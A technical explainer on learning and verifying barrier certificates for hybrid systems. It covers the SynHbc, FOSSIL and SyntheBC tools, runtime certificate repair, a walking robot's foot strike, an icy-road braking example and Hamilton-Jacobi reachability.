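SynHbc's networks use only addition and multiplication, so each one is a polynomial that the verifier can use directly. Each hidden unit multiplies two separately learned linear expressions in x, so it can represent more functions than a unit in earlier polynomial networks, which squared a single expression. For a system with two variables, Zhao and colleagues use ten hidden units and one output, and the whole network expands to a quadratic with six coefficients.

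Training minimises the sum of four terms, one for each barrier condition.

| Loss term | Where the samples come from | What it penalises when positive |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial set | B(q, x) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe sets | −B(q, x) |
| Flow | Mode invariants | ∇B · f − λB |
| Jump | Guards | B(q′, R(q, q′, x)) − γB(q, x), and −γ |

The learner adjusts λ and γ together with B. These learned multipliers only steer the training, because the verifier solves for its own.

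Each penalty has the form max(τ, violation) for a small positive τ, which is meant to enforce strict inequalities. As printed, however, the penalty is flat once the violation drops below τ, so training can stop while B still slightly violates an inequality. The verifier has to catch these cases.

The flow multiplier also makes training easier. A condition that applies only where B = 0 is hard to train on because a random sample almost never has B exactly zero. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, trained on a band of states where B is close to zero. They found that training could reduce the loss by leaving no samples in the band, so they changed the loss to reward samples in the band where B decreases. With the multiplier, SynHbc's condition applies throughout the mode, so every sample there is useful for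 training.

### Counterexamples from an ellipsoid

When the verifier fails, SynHbc first finds the state that violates a condition most. A single state teaches the network little, so the tool then builds a cluster of violations around it:

1. Find the nearest point with B = 0 and take the midpoint between it and the worst state.
2. Sample a ball around the midpoint and keep only the samples that really violate the condition.
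3. Compute the smallest ellipsoid that contains them, which is a convex problem.
4. Draw new training samples from the ellipsoid.

In an example with three variables and no jumps, the initial set is a ball of radius 1 around the origin. The first candidate barrier has B = +1.70 at (−0.628, −0.613, −0.480), on the edge of that ball, where B should be at most 0. SynHbc drew 100 samples from the ellipsoid around this violation and retrained. The next candidate has B = −2.33 at the same point and passed the verifier.

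Zhao and colleagues tested this step on eight benchmarks. On the only hybrid system, the loop took ten rounds with one counterexample per round, four with 100 drawn from a ball around the worst state, and three with 100 drawn from the ellipsoid. On two of the eight benchmarks, sampling from the ball took no more rounds than sampling from the ellipsoid. Most of the reduction in rounds therefore comes from using many counterexamples, and less from the shape of the region.

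### A system with two modes

Zhao and colleagues take their hybrid example from Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Darboux-type barrier certificates for safety verification of nonlinear hybrid systems*. Mode 1 covers x₁ from −5 to 0, and mode 2 covers x₁ from 0 to 5. In both modes x₂ lies between −5 and 5 and decays according to dx₂/dt = −x₂. The other variable follows

- dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ in mode 1;
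- dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₁²x₂ in mode 2.

The system starts in mode 1, within 0.5 of (−2, 2), and must never come within 0.5 of (2, 2) in mode 2. Both guards lie within 0.75 of the origin. The jump from mode 1 to mode 2 reverses the sign of x₁. The jump back subtracts 2 from x₁ and shifts x₂ by 1.

After three rounds, SynHbc returned these barriers, shown with signs reversed:

- B₁ = −2.072x₁² + 5.567x₁x₂ + 1.401x₁ − 8.004x₂² + 5.241x₂ − 1.086
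- B₂ = 0.647x₁² − 3.110x₁x₂ + 10.664x₁ + 7.298x₂² + 4.144x₂ − 13.916

Anyone can substitute a few states by hand.

| State | Mode | Role | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | 1 | Centre of the initial set | −56.0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | Centre of the unsafe set | +35.0 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1 | Before a jump to mode 2 | −2.3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2 | After that jump | −8.4 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | Before a jump to mode 1 | −13.9 |
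| (−2, 1) | 1 | After that jump, if x₂ shifts up | −26.1 |

All six signs are right. This is not a proof, because each guard contains infinitely many other states and B could be positive after a jump from one of them.

For the jump into mode 2, a sum-of-squares proof is short enough to write out. Take γ = 0 and η = 15. The landing state y lies within 0.75 of the origin, so the guard polynomial is 0.5625 − y₁² − y₂², and the expression to check is

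−B₂(y) − 15(0.5625 − y₁² − y₂²) = 14.353y₁² + 3.110y₁y₂ + 7.702y₂² − 10.664y₁ − 4.144y₂ + 5.479.

This quadratic has a minimum of about 3.2, near (0.35, 0.20), and any quadratic that is never negative is a sum of squares. Inside the disc, the term with the factor 15 only lowers the left-hand side, so −B₂ is at least 3.2 there. Every jump into mode 2, from anywhere in the guard, therefore lands at B = −3.2 or lower. This margin is far larger than any rounding error in the printed coefficients.

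The jump into mode 1 needs no calculation about the reset, because B₁ is negative throughout that mode. As a quadratic in x₂, B₁ has discriminant −35.3x₁² + 103.2x₁ − 7.3, which is negative whenever x₁ ≤ 0. B₁ therefore never reaches zero in mode 1, and it is negative at the origin. Every state of mode 1 is thus certified, whichever way the reset shifts x₂. A downward shift, for example, would take the origin to (−2, −1), where B₁ is −14.3. Mode 1 contains no unsafe states, so the training data did not require B₁ to be positive anywhere in it.

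This system can be proved safe in a few lines with simpler functions than the learned ones, namely B = −1 throughout mode 1 and B = x₁x₂ − 0.5 in mode 2. In mode 2, the product p = x₁x₂ changes at the rate 2p(p − 1), which is −0.5 when p = 0.5, so the flow condition from the four original barrier conditions holds. The product is at most 0.29 after a jump into mode 2 and at least 2.25 in the unsafe disc. The example shows that SynHbc can handle guards and resets, but it isn't a demanding test.

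### Results on 36 benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues ran SynHbc and four alternatives on 10 hybrid and 26 continuous systems, with a limit of one hour each. FOSSIL, which grew out of the work by Peruffo and colleagues, and SynNBC both learn neural barriers. PENBMI solves the bilinear problem directly. SOSTOOLS and YALMIP solve for B after the user fixes the multipliers.

| Tool | Hybrid systems solved (of 10) | Continuous systems solved (of 26) | Total |
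|---|---|---|---|
| SynHbc | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| FOSSIL | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| SynNBC | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| PENBMI | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| SOSTOOLS and YALMIP | 2 | 15 | 17 |

Eight of the ten hybrid systems have two variables and the other two have three. SynHbc took between 1 and 44 seconds on each. It took 33 minutes on the largest continuous system, which has 23 variables. These results give little indication of how SynHbc would perform on a hybrid system with ten variables, for example, where the guards and resets would also be harder to sample and check.

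On hybrid systems, the other learning tools can be compared with SynHbc mostly by which systems they accept. SynNBC handles only continuous systems. Zhao and colleagues describe FOSSIL as limited to systems that change their vector field when the state crosses from one region to another, with one barrier for all regions. The comparison with PENBMI, an older method that doesn't use learning, is more informative because PENBMI searches for the same kind of barrier as SynHbc. PENBMI solved five of the ten hybrid systems, taking 0.6 to 1.4 seconds on each. SynHbc solved all ten, but took 5 to 13 times as long as PENBMI on the five that both solved.

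### Solvers that check other kinds of network

FOSSIL uses the same kind of loop but a different verifier. Peruffo and colleagues write a formula whose solutions are the states that violate a barrier condition. They give it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over the real numbers has a solution. If the solver finds a solution, that state becomes a new training sample; otherwise, the candidate passes. They prefer this method to sums of squares because SMT solvers don't depend on unchecked floating-point results. The method also works for barriers and vector fields that are not polynomials.

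Their formula covers the initial, unsafe and flow conditions but has no clause for jumps. It doesn't need one when there is a single B and no reset, because B then has the same value before and after a switch. A reset would require a fourth clause. The flow clause looks only for states where B = 0 and its time derivative is positive, so even a sound solver would accept x³, which failed earlier as a barrier for dx/dt = 1. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), which builds on FOSSIL, uses the strict inequality, requiring the derivative to be negative wherever B = 0.

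SMT solving becomes slow as the number of variables grows. Zhao and colleagues paired ReLU barriers with an SMT solver, and the combination beat SynHbc on four of the continuous systems, which have two to six variables, but timed out on three others, which have 6, 8 and 13 variables.

SyntheBC, from a different group, also uses ReLU barriers, but with a different solver. In *Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) assign each ReLU unit a binary variable that records whether the unit passes its input on or outputs zero. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The jump condition can then be checked by maximising B_new at the landing state over all states in the guard where B_old ≤ 0. The condition holds if the maximum is at most 0.

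This method checks the original form of the jump condition, so it needs no multiplier and doesn't constrain jumps from uncertified states. However, the number of on-off combinations doubles with each hidden unit, although good solvers rule out most of them without trying each one. The method also requires enclosing curved guards and resets between piecewise linear functions. The solver reports how far its answer may be from the true maximum, and the tool accepts a certificate only if that gap is too small to change the sign.

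SyntheBC simulates trajectories from the initial set, including their jumps, and trains B to be non-positive along them. It has no loss term for jumps, and the only jumps in its training data are those that occurred in simulation, while SynHbc samples the guard itself. The verifier covers the whole guard in both cases, but learning may take more rounds if the training data miss part of it. The evaluation included three hybrid systems and eight continuous ones with up to 12 variables.

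### Adding a learned controller

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* trains a controller network and a barrier network together, and Edwards and colleagues also learn both, but neither method covers jumps. SynHbc does, but a typical network controller would make the vector field or the reset non-polynomial, so sum-of-squares checks would no longer apply.

One solution is to replace the network π with a polynomial p plus an error w. This first requires a proof that |π(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the relevant region, for instance with the bound propagation used for the racket. The controller's output is then p(x) + w for some w between −ε and ε. The verifier treats w as an extra variable with the polynomial constraint ε² − w² ≥ 0 and proves the flow and jump conditions for every allowed w, including the real network's error at each x.

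The racket network from the bouncing ball shows how good the approximation has to be. Its gain was κ(s) = 1.05 − 0.07 · max(0, s − 5) for arrival speeds s up to 6.325 m/s, and no ball was allowed to leave faster than 6.325 m/s. The best straight-line approximation has an error of up to 0.037. Allowing for that error, a ball might leave at 6.52 m/s, so the proof fails. The quadratic

p(s) = 1.07 − 0.00634(s − 2.5)²

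is within 0.02 of the network at every certified speed. The highest possible return speed is then 6.31 m/s, and the jump condition holds with very little to spare. The network's true maximum is 6.05 m/s, so the approximation has used up nearly all of the margin.

A higher degree would reduce the error but make the sum-of-squares matrices larger. Their size also grows quickly with the number of variables, so the method suits controllers with few inputs and smooth outputs.

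Yang, Wu and Lin (2020), in *An efficient framework for barrier certificate generation of uncertain nonlinear hybrid systems*, search for barriers in systems with this kind of bounded uncertainty. They first derive a system without uncertainty and use sums of squares to compute candidate barriers for it. The second part of their method uses interval analysis, which calculates with ranges of numbers.

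### Checking and repairing certificates during operation

All these tools finish their proof before the system runs. Two recent papers do part of this work at runtime, and neither handles resets.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check a neural barrier only near the states that the system visits. At regular intervals, a monitor computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach and verifies the barrier conditions there. If the conditions fail, the monitor raises a warning early enough for a backup to take over. This can require much less computation, because a grid over the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of variables, whereas a grid along one trajectory does not. The monitor also needs no access to the controller. Henzinger and colleagues applied it to a ReLU barrier for a satellite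 rendezvous.

Their model has only continuous flow. For a system with resets, the predicted region would have to include every state the system could jump to, and the monitor would also have to check the jump condition. A monitor that followed only the flow would predict that a falling ball passes through the racket.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with obstacles that appear after a controller and its barrier are deployed. They draw a box around the new obstacle, keep the old barrier outside the box and fit a new one inside. The new barrier reuses all but the last layer of an existing network. Its output is linear in the last layer's weights, so fitting them is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The program checks a finite grid of states and adds a safety margin to cover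 the states in between, based on how fast the functions can change. If no suitable weights exist, the method adjusts the controller inside the box and, as a last resort, retrains both networks there.

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four systems, adding five obstacles to each in turn, and it repaired every certificate. When retraining from scratch also succeeded, repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The first obstacle was often the slowest. For a pendulum, it took 932 seconds, mostly for local retraining, while the second and third took under 90 seconds each. Box size also mattered for the pendulum and a car climbing a hill, where a box 0.6 times the default size left no room for a repair and one 1.4 times the default size required retraining.

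The system now has two barriers that meet at the edge of the box, which raises the same question as a change of mode. Lv and colleagues impose a condition there related to SynHbc's jump inequality. When the state enters the box, the new barrier's highest value after the step must be at most λ times the old barrier's lowest value before it, for a constant λ between 0 and 1. A similar condition applies when the state leaves. Taking the worst value on each side separately makes this stricter than comparing each state with its own successor, but it requires only two bounds.

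Crossing the edge changes which barrier and controller apply, but it doesn't reset the state. The proof also assumes that the system's dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that nearby states stay close after one time step. A reset usually breaks this assumption at the boundary of its guard, where one state jumps and its neighbour doesn't. The margin that covers the gaps between grid points would no longer be valid there, so the two sides of the boundary would have to be checked separately.

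## A walking robot: learning a barrier through the foot strike

The compass gait walker is a pair of straight legs joined at a hip, like a drawing compass. It can walk down a gentle ramp without motors because the descent replaces the energy it loses each time a foot hits the ground. Lindemann and colleagues learned a barrier for a motorised version. The walker's equations contain sines and cosines, so the sum-of-squares checks for polynomial systems do not apply directly. The researchers instead impose the barrier conditions at sampled states and use a bound on how fast the functions can change to cover the states in between.

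### The foot strike as a reset

The stance leg has its foot on the ramp while the swing leg moves freely. The state consists of four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each leg. The walker in the experiment has 10 kg at the hip and 5 kg in each leg. Its legs are 1 m long, and the ramp is sloped at 0.0525 radians, or about 3 degrees. Motors can apply torque at the hip and the stance ankle.

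A jump occurs when the swing foot lands on the ramp in front of the stance foot. Since the legs are equally long, both feet touch the ramp only when the legs lean equally far to either side of the line perpendicular to it. This fixes the sum of the two leg angles, so the jump set lies on a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional state space. (Legs without knees would also scrape the ramp in mid-stride, and models of this walker usually ignore that contact.)

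The reset map swaps the legs, so that the swing leg becomes the stance leg, and it changes both angular velocities. Lindemann and colleagues base their walker on the robot simulator Drake and do not print the impact formula. The usual derivation assumes that the foot neither bounces nor slips and that the rear foot leaves the ground at the same instant. The impact then preserves the angular momentum of the whole robot about the new stance foot, and that of the rear leg about the hip. For the masses and lengths above, with each leg's centre of mass at its midpoint, this gives

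s⁺ = (10c·s − w) / (13 − 4c²),

w⁺ = 2c·s⁺ − s.

Here s and w are the angular velocities of the stance and swing legs just before the strike, s⁺ and w⁺ are those of the new stance and swing legs just after it, and c is the cosine of the angle between the legs.

Suppose the legs are 0.54 radians apart, with s = 1.5 and w = 1.8 radians per second. After the strike, the new stance leg turns at 1.10 radians per second and the new swing leg at 0.39. These values are close to those of the steady unpowered gait, in which each step lowers the robot by about 2.8 cm and releases 5.5 joules of potential energy, the same amount that the strike removes.

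The motors cannot change the state this jump produces, because the model treats the impact as instantaneous and a finite torque has no effect in zero time. *HyRRT-Connect* (Wang and Sanfelice, 2025) writes a similar robot, with a torso and six state variables, in the (C, F, D, G) form, and the input does not affect the reset there either. In that model, a step ends when the planted leg reaches a fixed angle while moving forwards. The paper uses the model to plan motions and does not look for a barrier. In both robots, the controller has to prepare for the strike during the flow before it.

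### One condition for each input

A hybrid control barrier function is a single function B that satisfies two conditions. With signs reversed to match the convention here, they are:

- Flow condition: at every state in the sampled part of the flow set, some admissible flow input makes dB/dt ≤ α(−B).
- Jump condition: at every state in the sampled part of the jump set, some admissible jump input makes B ≤ 0 at the landing state.

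The function α is increasing and α(0) = 0. If α(r) = 2r, for example, this condition is the same as SynHbc's flow condition with the constant multiplier λ = −2, except for the strict inequality. The same comparison argument shows that it works.

The jump condition is Prajna's convex version with λ = 0, restricted to the sampled part of the jump set, so it also covers jumps from uncertified states. The walker has no jump input to choose, so the condition constrains only B.

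Suppose the data contain strikes with s between 1.3 and 1.7, and the other values as above, but B certifies only those between 1.4 and 1.6. The original jump condition would require B ≤ 0 for landing speeds s⁺ from 1.02 to 1.19. The stricter version requires it from 0.93 to 1.27, a range twice as wide, and the controller must then keep the extra states safe during the next step. If it can't, no suitable B exists for these data, even though the smaller certified set might be safe. Leaving the troublesome strikes out of the data would require guessing which ones they are before B exists.

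In return, the condition is easier to train on. The landing state of each sampled jump is known, so the condition is an upper limit on B at that point. If B is a weighted sum of fixed functions, this limit is a linear inequality in the weights. The original condition requires either B > 0 before the jump or B ≤ 0 after it, and the weights that satisfy it need not form a convex set.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

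The training data are states and inputs from runs in which an existing controller kept the system safe. The method assumes known equations of motion. It tries to certify only states within a small radius of a sample, and it surrounds this region with a ring of states that B must leave uncertified. The ring states may be safe, but excluding them keeps the certified set from spreading into regions without data.

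| Samples | Requirement on B |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated states away from the edge | B ≤ −γ₁ |
| Ring states | B ≥ γ₂ |
| Demonstrated flow states and inputs | dB/dt ≤ α(−B) − γ₃ |
| Demonstrated jump states and inputs | B ≤ −γ₄ at the landing state |

Each γ is a positive margin. The method also limits how fast B and the two conditions may change from one state to the next. Among the functions that meet these requirements, it looks for the one with the smallest norm.

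The first row leaves out states near the edge because B cannot change sign abruptly. In the walker experiment, γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.3, so B must rise by 0.6 between a safe sample and a ring sample. If B can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, the two samples must be at least 0.12 apart.

The flow condition requires that some input satisfy the inequality, but the learning problem checks only the input the demonstrator used. Passing this check shows that a suitable input exists, but the method may reject a B for which a different input would have worked.

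When B is a neural network, Lindemann and colleagues replace the requirements with penalties and minimise their weighted sum. Training can therefore end with some requirements unmet, so someone has to check all of them afterwards.

### From samples to all nearby states

Let Q(z) be the value of B after a jump from z. A Lipschitz constant of Q is a number L such that Q changes by at most L times the distance between any two states. If Q(zᵢ) ≤ −γ at a sample zᵢ, then every state z within distance ε of it satisfies

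Q(z) ≤ Q(zᵢ) + Lε ≤ −γ + Lε.

The right-hand side is at most 0 if ε ≤ γ/L, so one sample proves the jump condition for its whole neighbourhood. The same argument extends the flow condition and the requirement on the ring from samples to their neighbourhoods. It is called a covering argument because the neighbourhoods must together cover the region where the condition has to hold.

With a margin of 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, each sample covers a radius of 0.02. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, that region is a cube with sides of 0.04. Covering a unit cube takes 25 samples along each axis, which is 15,625 in three dimensions and 390,625 in four. With straight-line distance, the corners of these cubes are more than 0.02 from their centres, so a cubic grid needs 44 samples per axis in three dimensions (85,184 in total) and 50 in four (6.25 million).

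The reset map makes this harder because it can move nearby states apart. If it stretches distances by a factor of up to L_R, and B has Lipschitz constant L_B, then Q can have a constant as large as L_R · L_B. For example, if the walker's legs are 0.55 radians apart at the strike instead of 0.54, the speed of the new swing leg drops from 0.387 to 0.356, a change about three times as large as the change in angle. In the worst direction along the jump set, the impact formula stretches small distances near this gait by a factor of 4.9. If the 5 above is the constant of B itself, Q's constant can be about 24. The radius then shrinks from 0.02 to 0.004, and the number of samples needed on the three-dimensional jump set rises more than a hundredfold.

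The same multiplication appears in *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, by Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice. They learn Lyapunov functions, which decrease along flows and at jumps and so show that a system settles near a target. Their jump condition compares the function V after the jump with V before it, so the condition's Lipschitz constant can reach L_R · L_V + L_V. They point out that V must be steep enough to decrease by the required margin but smooth enough for the samples to cover the gaps between them. If the grid is coarse and the reset stretches distances a lot, there may be no V that meets both requirements.

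Verification also requires Lipschitz constants, and computing one exactly for a neural network is NP-hard. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid bound that is usually far too large, and semidefinite programming gives a tighter one. The flow condition, unlike the jump condition, also needs a Lipschitz constant for the gradient of B. Lindemann and colleagues knew of no general method for finding this constant except sampling, which can underestimate it by missing the point where the gradient changes fastest. Montenegro and colleagues derive an explicit bound for a class of networks with smooth activation functions.

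Lindemann and colleagues checked the covering conditions for their controlled ball, which has only two state variables. On an evenly spaced grid, the conditions for flows and jumps held at 98.74% of the data points, with Lipschitz constants estimated from the gradients at those points. Even for this small system, the result is not a proof, which would require the conditions to hold at every data point and the Lipschitz constants to be guaranteed rather than estimated.

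### Few samples on a thin jump set

A walking robot spends almost all its time in flow and crosses the jump set only for an instant at each step. The walker data came from 500 runs of up to 750 time steps of 0.01 seconds each, giving up to 375,000 flow states. The robot takes a step roughly every three quarters of a second, so there are about ten foot strikes per run and 5,000 in total, or one for about every 75 flow states. A simulator that only recorded the state every 0.01 seconds would almost never record one exactly on the jump set, so Lindemann and colleagues use a solver that detects the moment of impact.

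The strikes are also poorly spread out. Every run starts with the stance leg upright and turning at 0.4 radians per second. Only the swing leg's starting angle and speed vary, by up to 0.2 radians and 0.5 radians per second respectively, so the first strikes cover at most a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional jump set. Later strikes cluster together as the walker settles into its steady gait. If a stumble brings the foot down unusually early, that strike may lie far from every sample.

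More runs of the same kind would mostly add strikes where there are already many. Since the equations are known, one can instead sample states on the jump set and compute the state after each jump, much as SynHbc samples its guards. The walker has no jump input, so this doesn't require a demonstrator. But someone then has to decide which of these strikes B should allow, which the demonstrations would otherwise determine.

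### The walker experiment

The demonstrations came from an energy-based controller that applies torque only at the hip. It pushes the robot's total mechanical energy towards 153.244 joules, the value for the steady unpowered gait. Lindemann and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on these demonstrations, with margins of 0.3 for the sign of B and 0.05 for the flow and jump conditions.

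Building a ring around the data is difficult in four dimensions, so an algorithm instead finds the edge of the data. It counts how many other samples lie close to each demonstrated state and treats states with few neighbours as the edge. In an illustration with ten runs, the cut-off was 50 neighbours within a distance of 0.035. Training then uses these edge states as ring samples. But they come from the demonstrations and lie inside the region to be certified, whereas the theorem needs samples that cover a ring outside it.

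The shortcut may also cause trouble at the foot strike, where the algorithm could mark ordinary strikes as states to leave uncertified, although the robot has to pass through one at every step. The jump set forms part of the edge of the flow set, so states near it have neighbours on only one side. When Lindemann and colleagues tested the algorithm on points filling a cube, it marked most of the points on the outer faces as edge points. They don't report how many strikes it marked on the walker.

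After training, B served as a safety filter. At each moment, the filter solved a small optimisation problem to find the torque closest to the nominal controller's output among those that satisfied the flow condition. In this test, the nominal controller always output zero torque. From one starting state, the walker fell without the filter and kept walking with it. The filter almost always intervened when B rose above −0.3.

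In a second test, Lindemann and colleagues varied the swing leg's starting angle and speed and counted a run as successful if the walker took at least eight steps. The filter succeeded from a similar range of starting states to the energy-based controller, even though the filter's nominal controller did nothing. It also succeeded from some starting states where the energy-based controller failed. Lindemann and colleagues suspect that the certified set attracts nearby states, but leave this to future work.

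These results do not prove that the walker is safe. Lindemann and colleagues report how well the trained network meets its training constraints and how the simulated runs end, but they report no Lipschitz constants and no check of the covering conditions. Those conditions would be hard to meet. Even if B changed by at most 1 per unit of distance, a jump margin of 0.05 and a stretch of 4.9 would require a sample within about 0.01 of each strike to be certified. The evidence for safety across foot strikes therefore comes from simulation, and eight steps last only about six seconds.

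### Learning the flow and jump maps

The covering argument needs the equations for both the swing and the impact. When these are unknown, networks can approximate them from recorded motion. In *Neural Hybrid Equations*, Ochoa and Sanfelice replace the flow map F and the jump map G with networks but keep the true flow and jump sets. They prove that if F and G are Lipschitz, large enough networks can reproduce the true solutions to any desired accuracy over a bounded stretch of hybrid time.

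Their error bound shows how demanding this can be. Suppose the networks are within ε of F and G, whose Lipschitz constants are L_F and L_G. If the two systems start from the same state, then as long as elapsed time plus the number of jumps is at most a whole number τ, their states differ by at most

(1 + L_G)^τ · e^(L_F·τ) · τ · ε.

For a bouncing ball with both constants equal to 1 and τ = 10, this bound is about 230 million times ε. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the networks would have to match the true maps to within 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Part of this is slack, because the bound multiplies an existing error by 1 + L_G at each jump, while a jump multiplies it by at most L_G. But L_G is at least 4.9 for the walker, so any worst-case bound of this kind grows quickly with each step, even though the steady gait damps small disturbances.

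A barrier proof needs much less accuracy because it involves comparing each state only with the next, so errors don't build up over time. If a learned reset map is always within 0.01 of the true landing state and B has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the true value of B after a jump is at most 0.05 above the predicted value. Requiring B ≤ −0.05 at the predicted landing state is therefore enough, but that would use up the walker's whole jump margin and leave nothing to cover the gaps between samples.

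The timing of jumps is a separate problem. In the theory of Ochoa and Sanfelice, the learned system jumps whenever the true system does. A model running on its own would have to predict each strike. If it were a millisecond late, each leg angle would be off by about 0.54 radians for that millisecond, because the true walker would have swapped its legs and the model would not. Ochoa and Sanfelice warn that solutions can diverge in this way even if the flow map is perfect, and they leave the case of learned flow and jump sets to future work. A barrier proof could allow for an uncertain strike surface by permitting jumps anywhere in a thicker set around it and checking the jump condition on that whole set.

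Their numerical test used a bouncing ball that keeps 80% of its speed at each impact. Two networks with 708 parameters in total learned the flow and jump maps from eight sample trajectories. From a starting state not used in training, the predicted trajectory closely followed the true one, even for some time beyond the training period. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, the mean squared error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. This error is averaged over starting states, so the result doesn't limit the error from the worst one, and they don't attempt a safety certificate.

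### Several barriers at once

A safe set often has several limits, such as a minimum and a maximum speed. Jirwankar and colleagues use a separate barrier for each limit and certify the states where all of them are at most 0. They design these barriers by hand. The barriers may have kinks, while Lindemann and colleagues require B to be twice continuously differentiable.

Their jump condition for each barrier applies only where that barrier is already at most 0, and their pendulum example shows why this matters. The pendulum must keep its energy E within a band while it strikes a wall, and at each impact the controller chooses the coefficient of restitution r, between 0 and 1. Suppose the pendulum has energy 1 when it rests against the wall, and the band runs from 2 to 5. The barriers are B₁ = E − 5 and B₂ = 2 − E. An impact multiplies the speed by r, so it changes the energy from E to 1 +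 r²(E − 1).

An impact never raises the energy, so B₁ can't become positive at a jump. To keep B₂ at most 0, the controller must choose r so that r² ≥ 1/(E − 1). At E = 5, any r from 0.5 to 1 works. At E = 2, only r = 1, a perfectly elastic impact, works. At E = 1.5, no r works, because the pendulum can't leave the wall with more energy than it had when it hit. A jump condition covering the whole jump set would therefore rule out this band. Jirwankar and colleagues don't apply the condition at E = 1.5, because B₂ is positive there before the impact.

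Their condition is still slightly stricter than necessary because it checks each barrier separately, which is simpler than checking only the states where all of them are at most 0. For example, a pendulum arriving with E = 10 is already outside the band, but B₂ is negative there, so the condition on B₂ still requires r to be at least 1/3. They also require every jump from a certified state to land in the flow set or the jump set, because a barrier gives no useful information about a state that the model does not cover.

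The framework handles states on curved spaces, such as the circle of pendulum angles, where 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together. It also yields a safety filter that acts at jumps as well as during flows. If a nominal controller output r = 0.3 at E = 5, the filter would raise r to 0.5, the smallest change that keeps the pendulum in the band. The walker's filter cannot make such a correction at a foot strike, because it acts only through the torques it applies beforehand.

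## A braking car and a jumping robot: computing safe states backwards through a switch

The walker and the pendulum both change speed at an impact. A jump can be dangerous even if it changes no continuous variable, because the controller may have less power in the new mode. A car that drives from a dry road onto ice keeps its position and speed but loses most of its braking force.

Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² on the dry road and at 2 m/s² on ice. Braking at rate a from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), so from 20 m/s the car stops in 25 m on the dry road and in 100 m on ice. Now suppose the ice begins 40 m before an obstacle. To stop in time, the car must enter the ice with v²/4 ≤ 40, that is, at no more than 12.6 m/s. Full braking over a distance d of dry road lowers v² by 16d, so at distance d before the ice the car needs

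v² ≤ 160 + 16d.

At 20 m/s it has to start braking at least 15 m before the ice.

A designer who considers each surface separately would get a different answer. Let d be negative once the car is on the ice, so that the obstacle is always d + 40 metres ahead. The two barriers are then:

- dry road: B = v² − 16(d + 40);
- ice: B = v² − 4(d + 40).

Each barrier is correct for a road with only that surface. But at the edge of the ice, the dry barrier certifies speeds up to 25.3 m/s and the ice barrier only up to 12.6 m/s. A car that arrives at 20 m/s has B = −240 just before the edge and B = +240 just after it. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at √240 = 15.5 m/s. A safety filter based on the dry barrier wouldn't prevent this, because it lets a car at 20 m/s continue until 25 m before the obstacle, and by then the car is on the ice.

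### Unsafe switching sets

*Safe Control Synthesis for Hybrid Systems through Local Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses the same situation to motivate its method. For a transition from mode q to mode q′, it defines the unsafe switching set as the states in the guard that are certified as safe in mode q but not in mode q′. For the car, these are the states at the edge of the ice with speeds above 12.6 m/s and up to 25.3 m/s. The paper's model has no resets. With a reset, one would have to check whether the landing state R(q, q′, x), rather than x, is certified in mode q′, and the unsafe switching set would contain exactly the states that violate the jump condition.

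The certified set must exclude both these states and any state from which the system will enter them whatever the controller does. For example, a car doing 20 m/s at 5 m before the ice is not yet in the unsafe switching set, but it can't brake hard enough to stay out. Yang and colleagues therefore compute all the states from which entry is unavoidable and shrink the barrier of mode q until it certifies none of them. For the car on the dry road, this gives B = v² − 16d − 160, which matches the inequality derived above.

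The alternative is a single barrier for both modes. Yang and colleagues require such a barrier to satisfy the flow condition in every mode at every state, so it has to be based on braking on ice even where the road is dry. The ice barrier above meets this requirement, but it makes a car at 20 m/s start slowing down 60 m before the ice instead of 15 m. The car still enters the ice at 12.6 m/s, but about half a second later than with separate barriers. The earlier braking and the delay come from the requirement rather than from using one function. The two separate barriers both equal v² − 160 at the edge of the ice, so one could join them into a single function with a kink there.

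If a mode has several possible successors, Yang and colleagues refine its barrier for each one and certify only the states that pass for all of them. This is sufficient for safety but can be too strict. In an example they give, no state passes for both successors, although the controller could always steer safely towards one of them.

### Working backwards from failure

For the car, we found the unavoidable states by hand. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes them for general nonlinear systems by starting from the failures and working backwards in time. (A forward method starts from the initial states instead.)

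Let ℓ(x) be a function that is positive exactly at the failure states, so a trajectory includes a failure exactly when the maximum of ℓ along it is positive. The value function V(q, x) is the maximum reached from state (q, x) when the controller minimizes it and any disturbance maximizes it. Some controller can guarantee safety from (q, x) exactly when V(q, x) is at most 0, so V can serve as a barrier with the sign convention used here.

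The calculation begins at the end of a chosen time horizon, where V = ℓ. It then steps back by a short time δ:

V(x, t − δ) = max{ ℓ(x), min over u of V(x + δ·f(x, u), t) }.

A state is unsafe if it is already a failure or if every input leads to an unsafe state one step later. With a disturbance, the minimum over inputs is taken after the disturbance has chosen its worst response to each. As δ shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, shown here without a disturbance:

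max{ ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + min over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0.

Repeating the steps until V stops changing gives the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever. If the computation stops earlier, it shows only that the controller can avoid failure over the time horizon computed so far.

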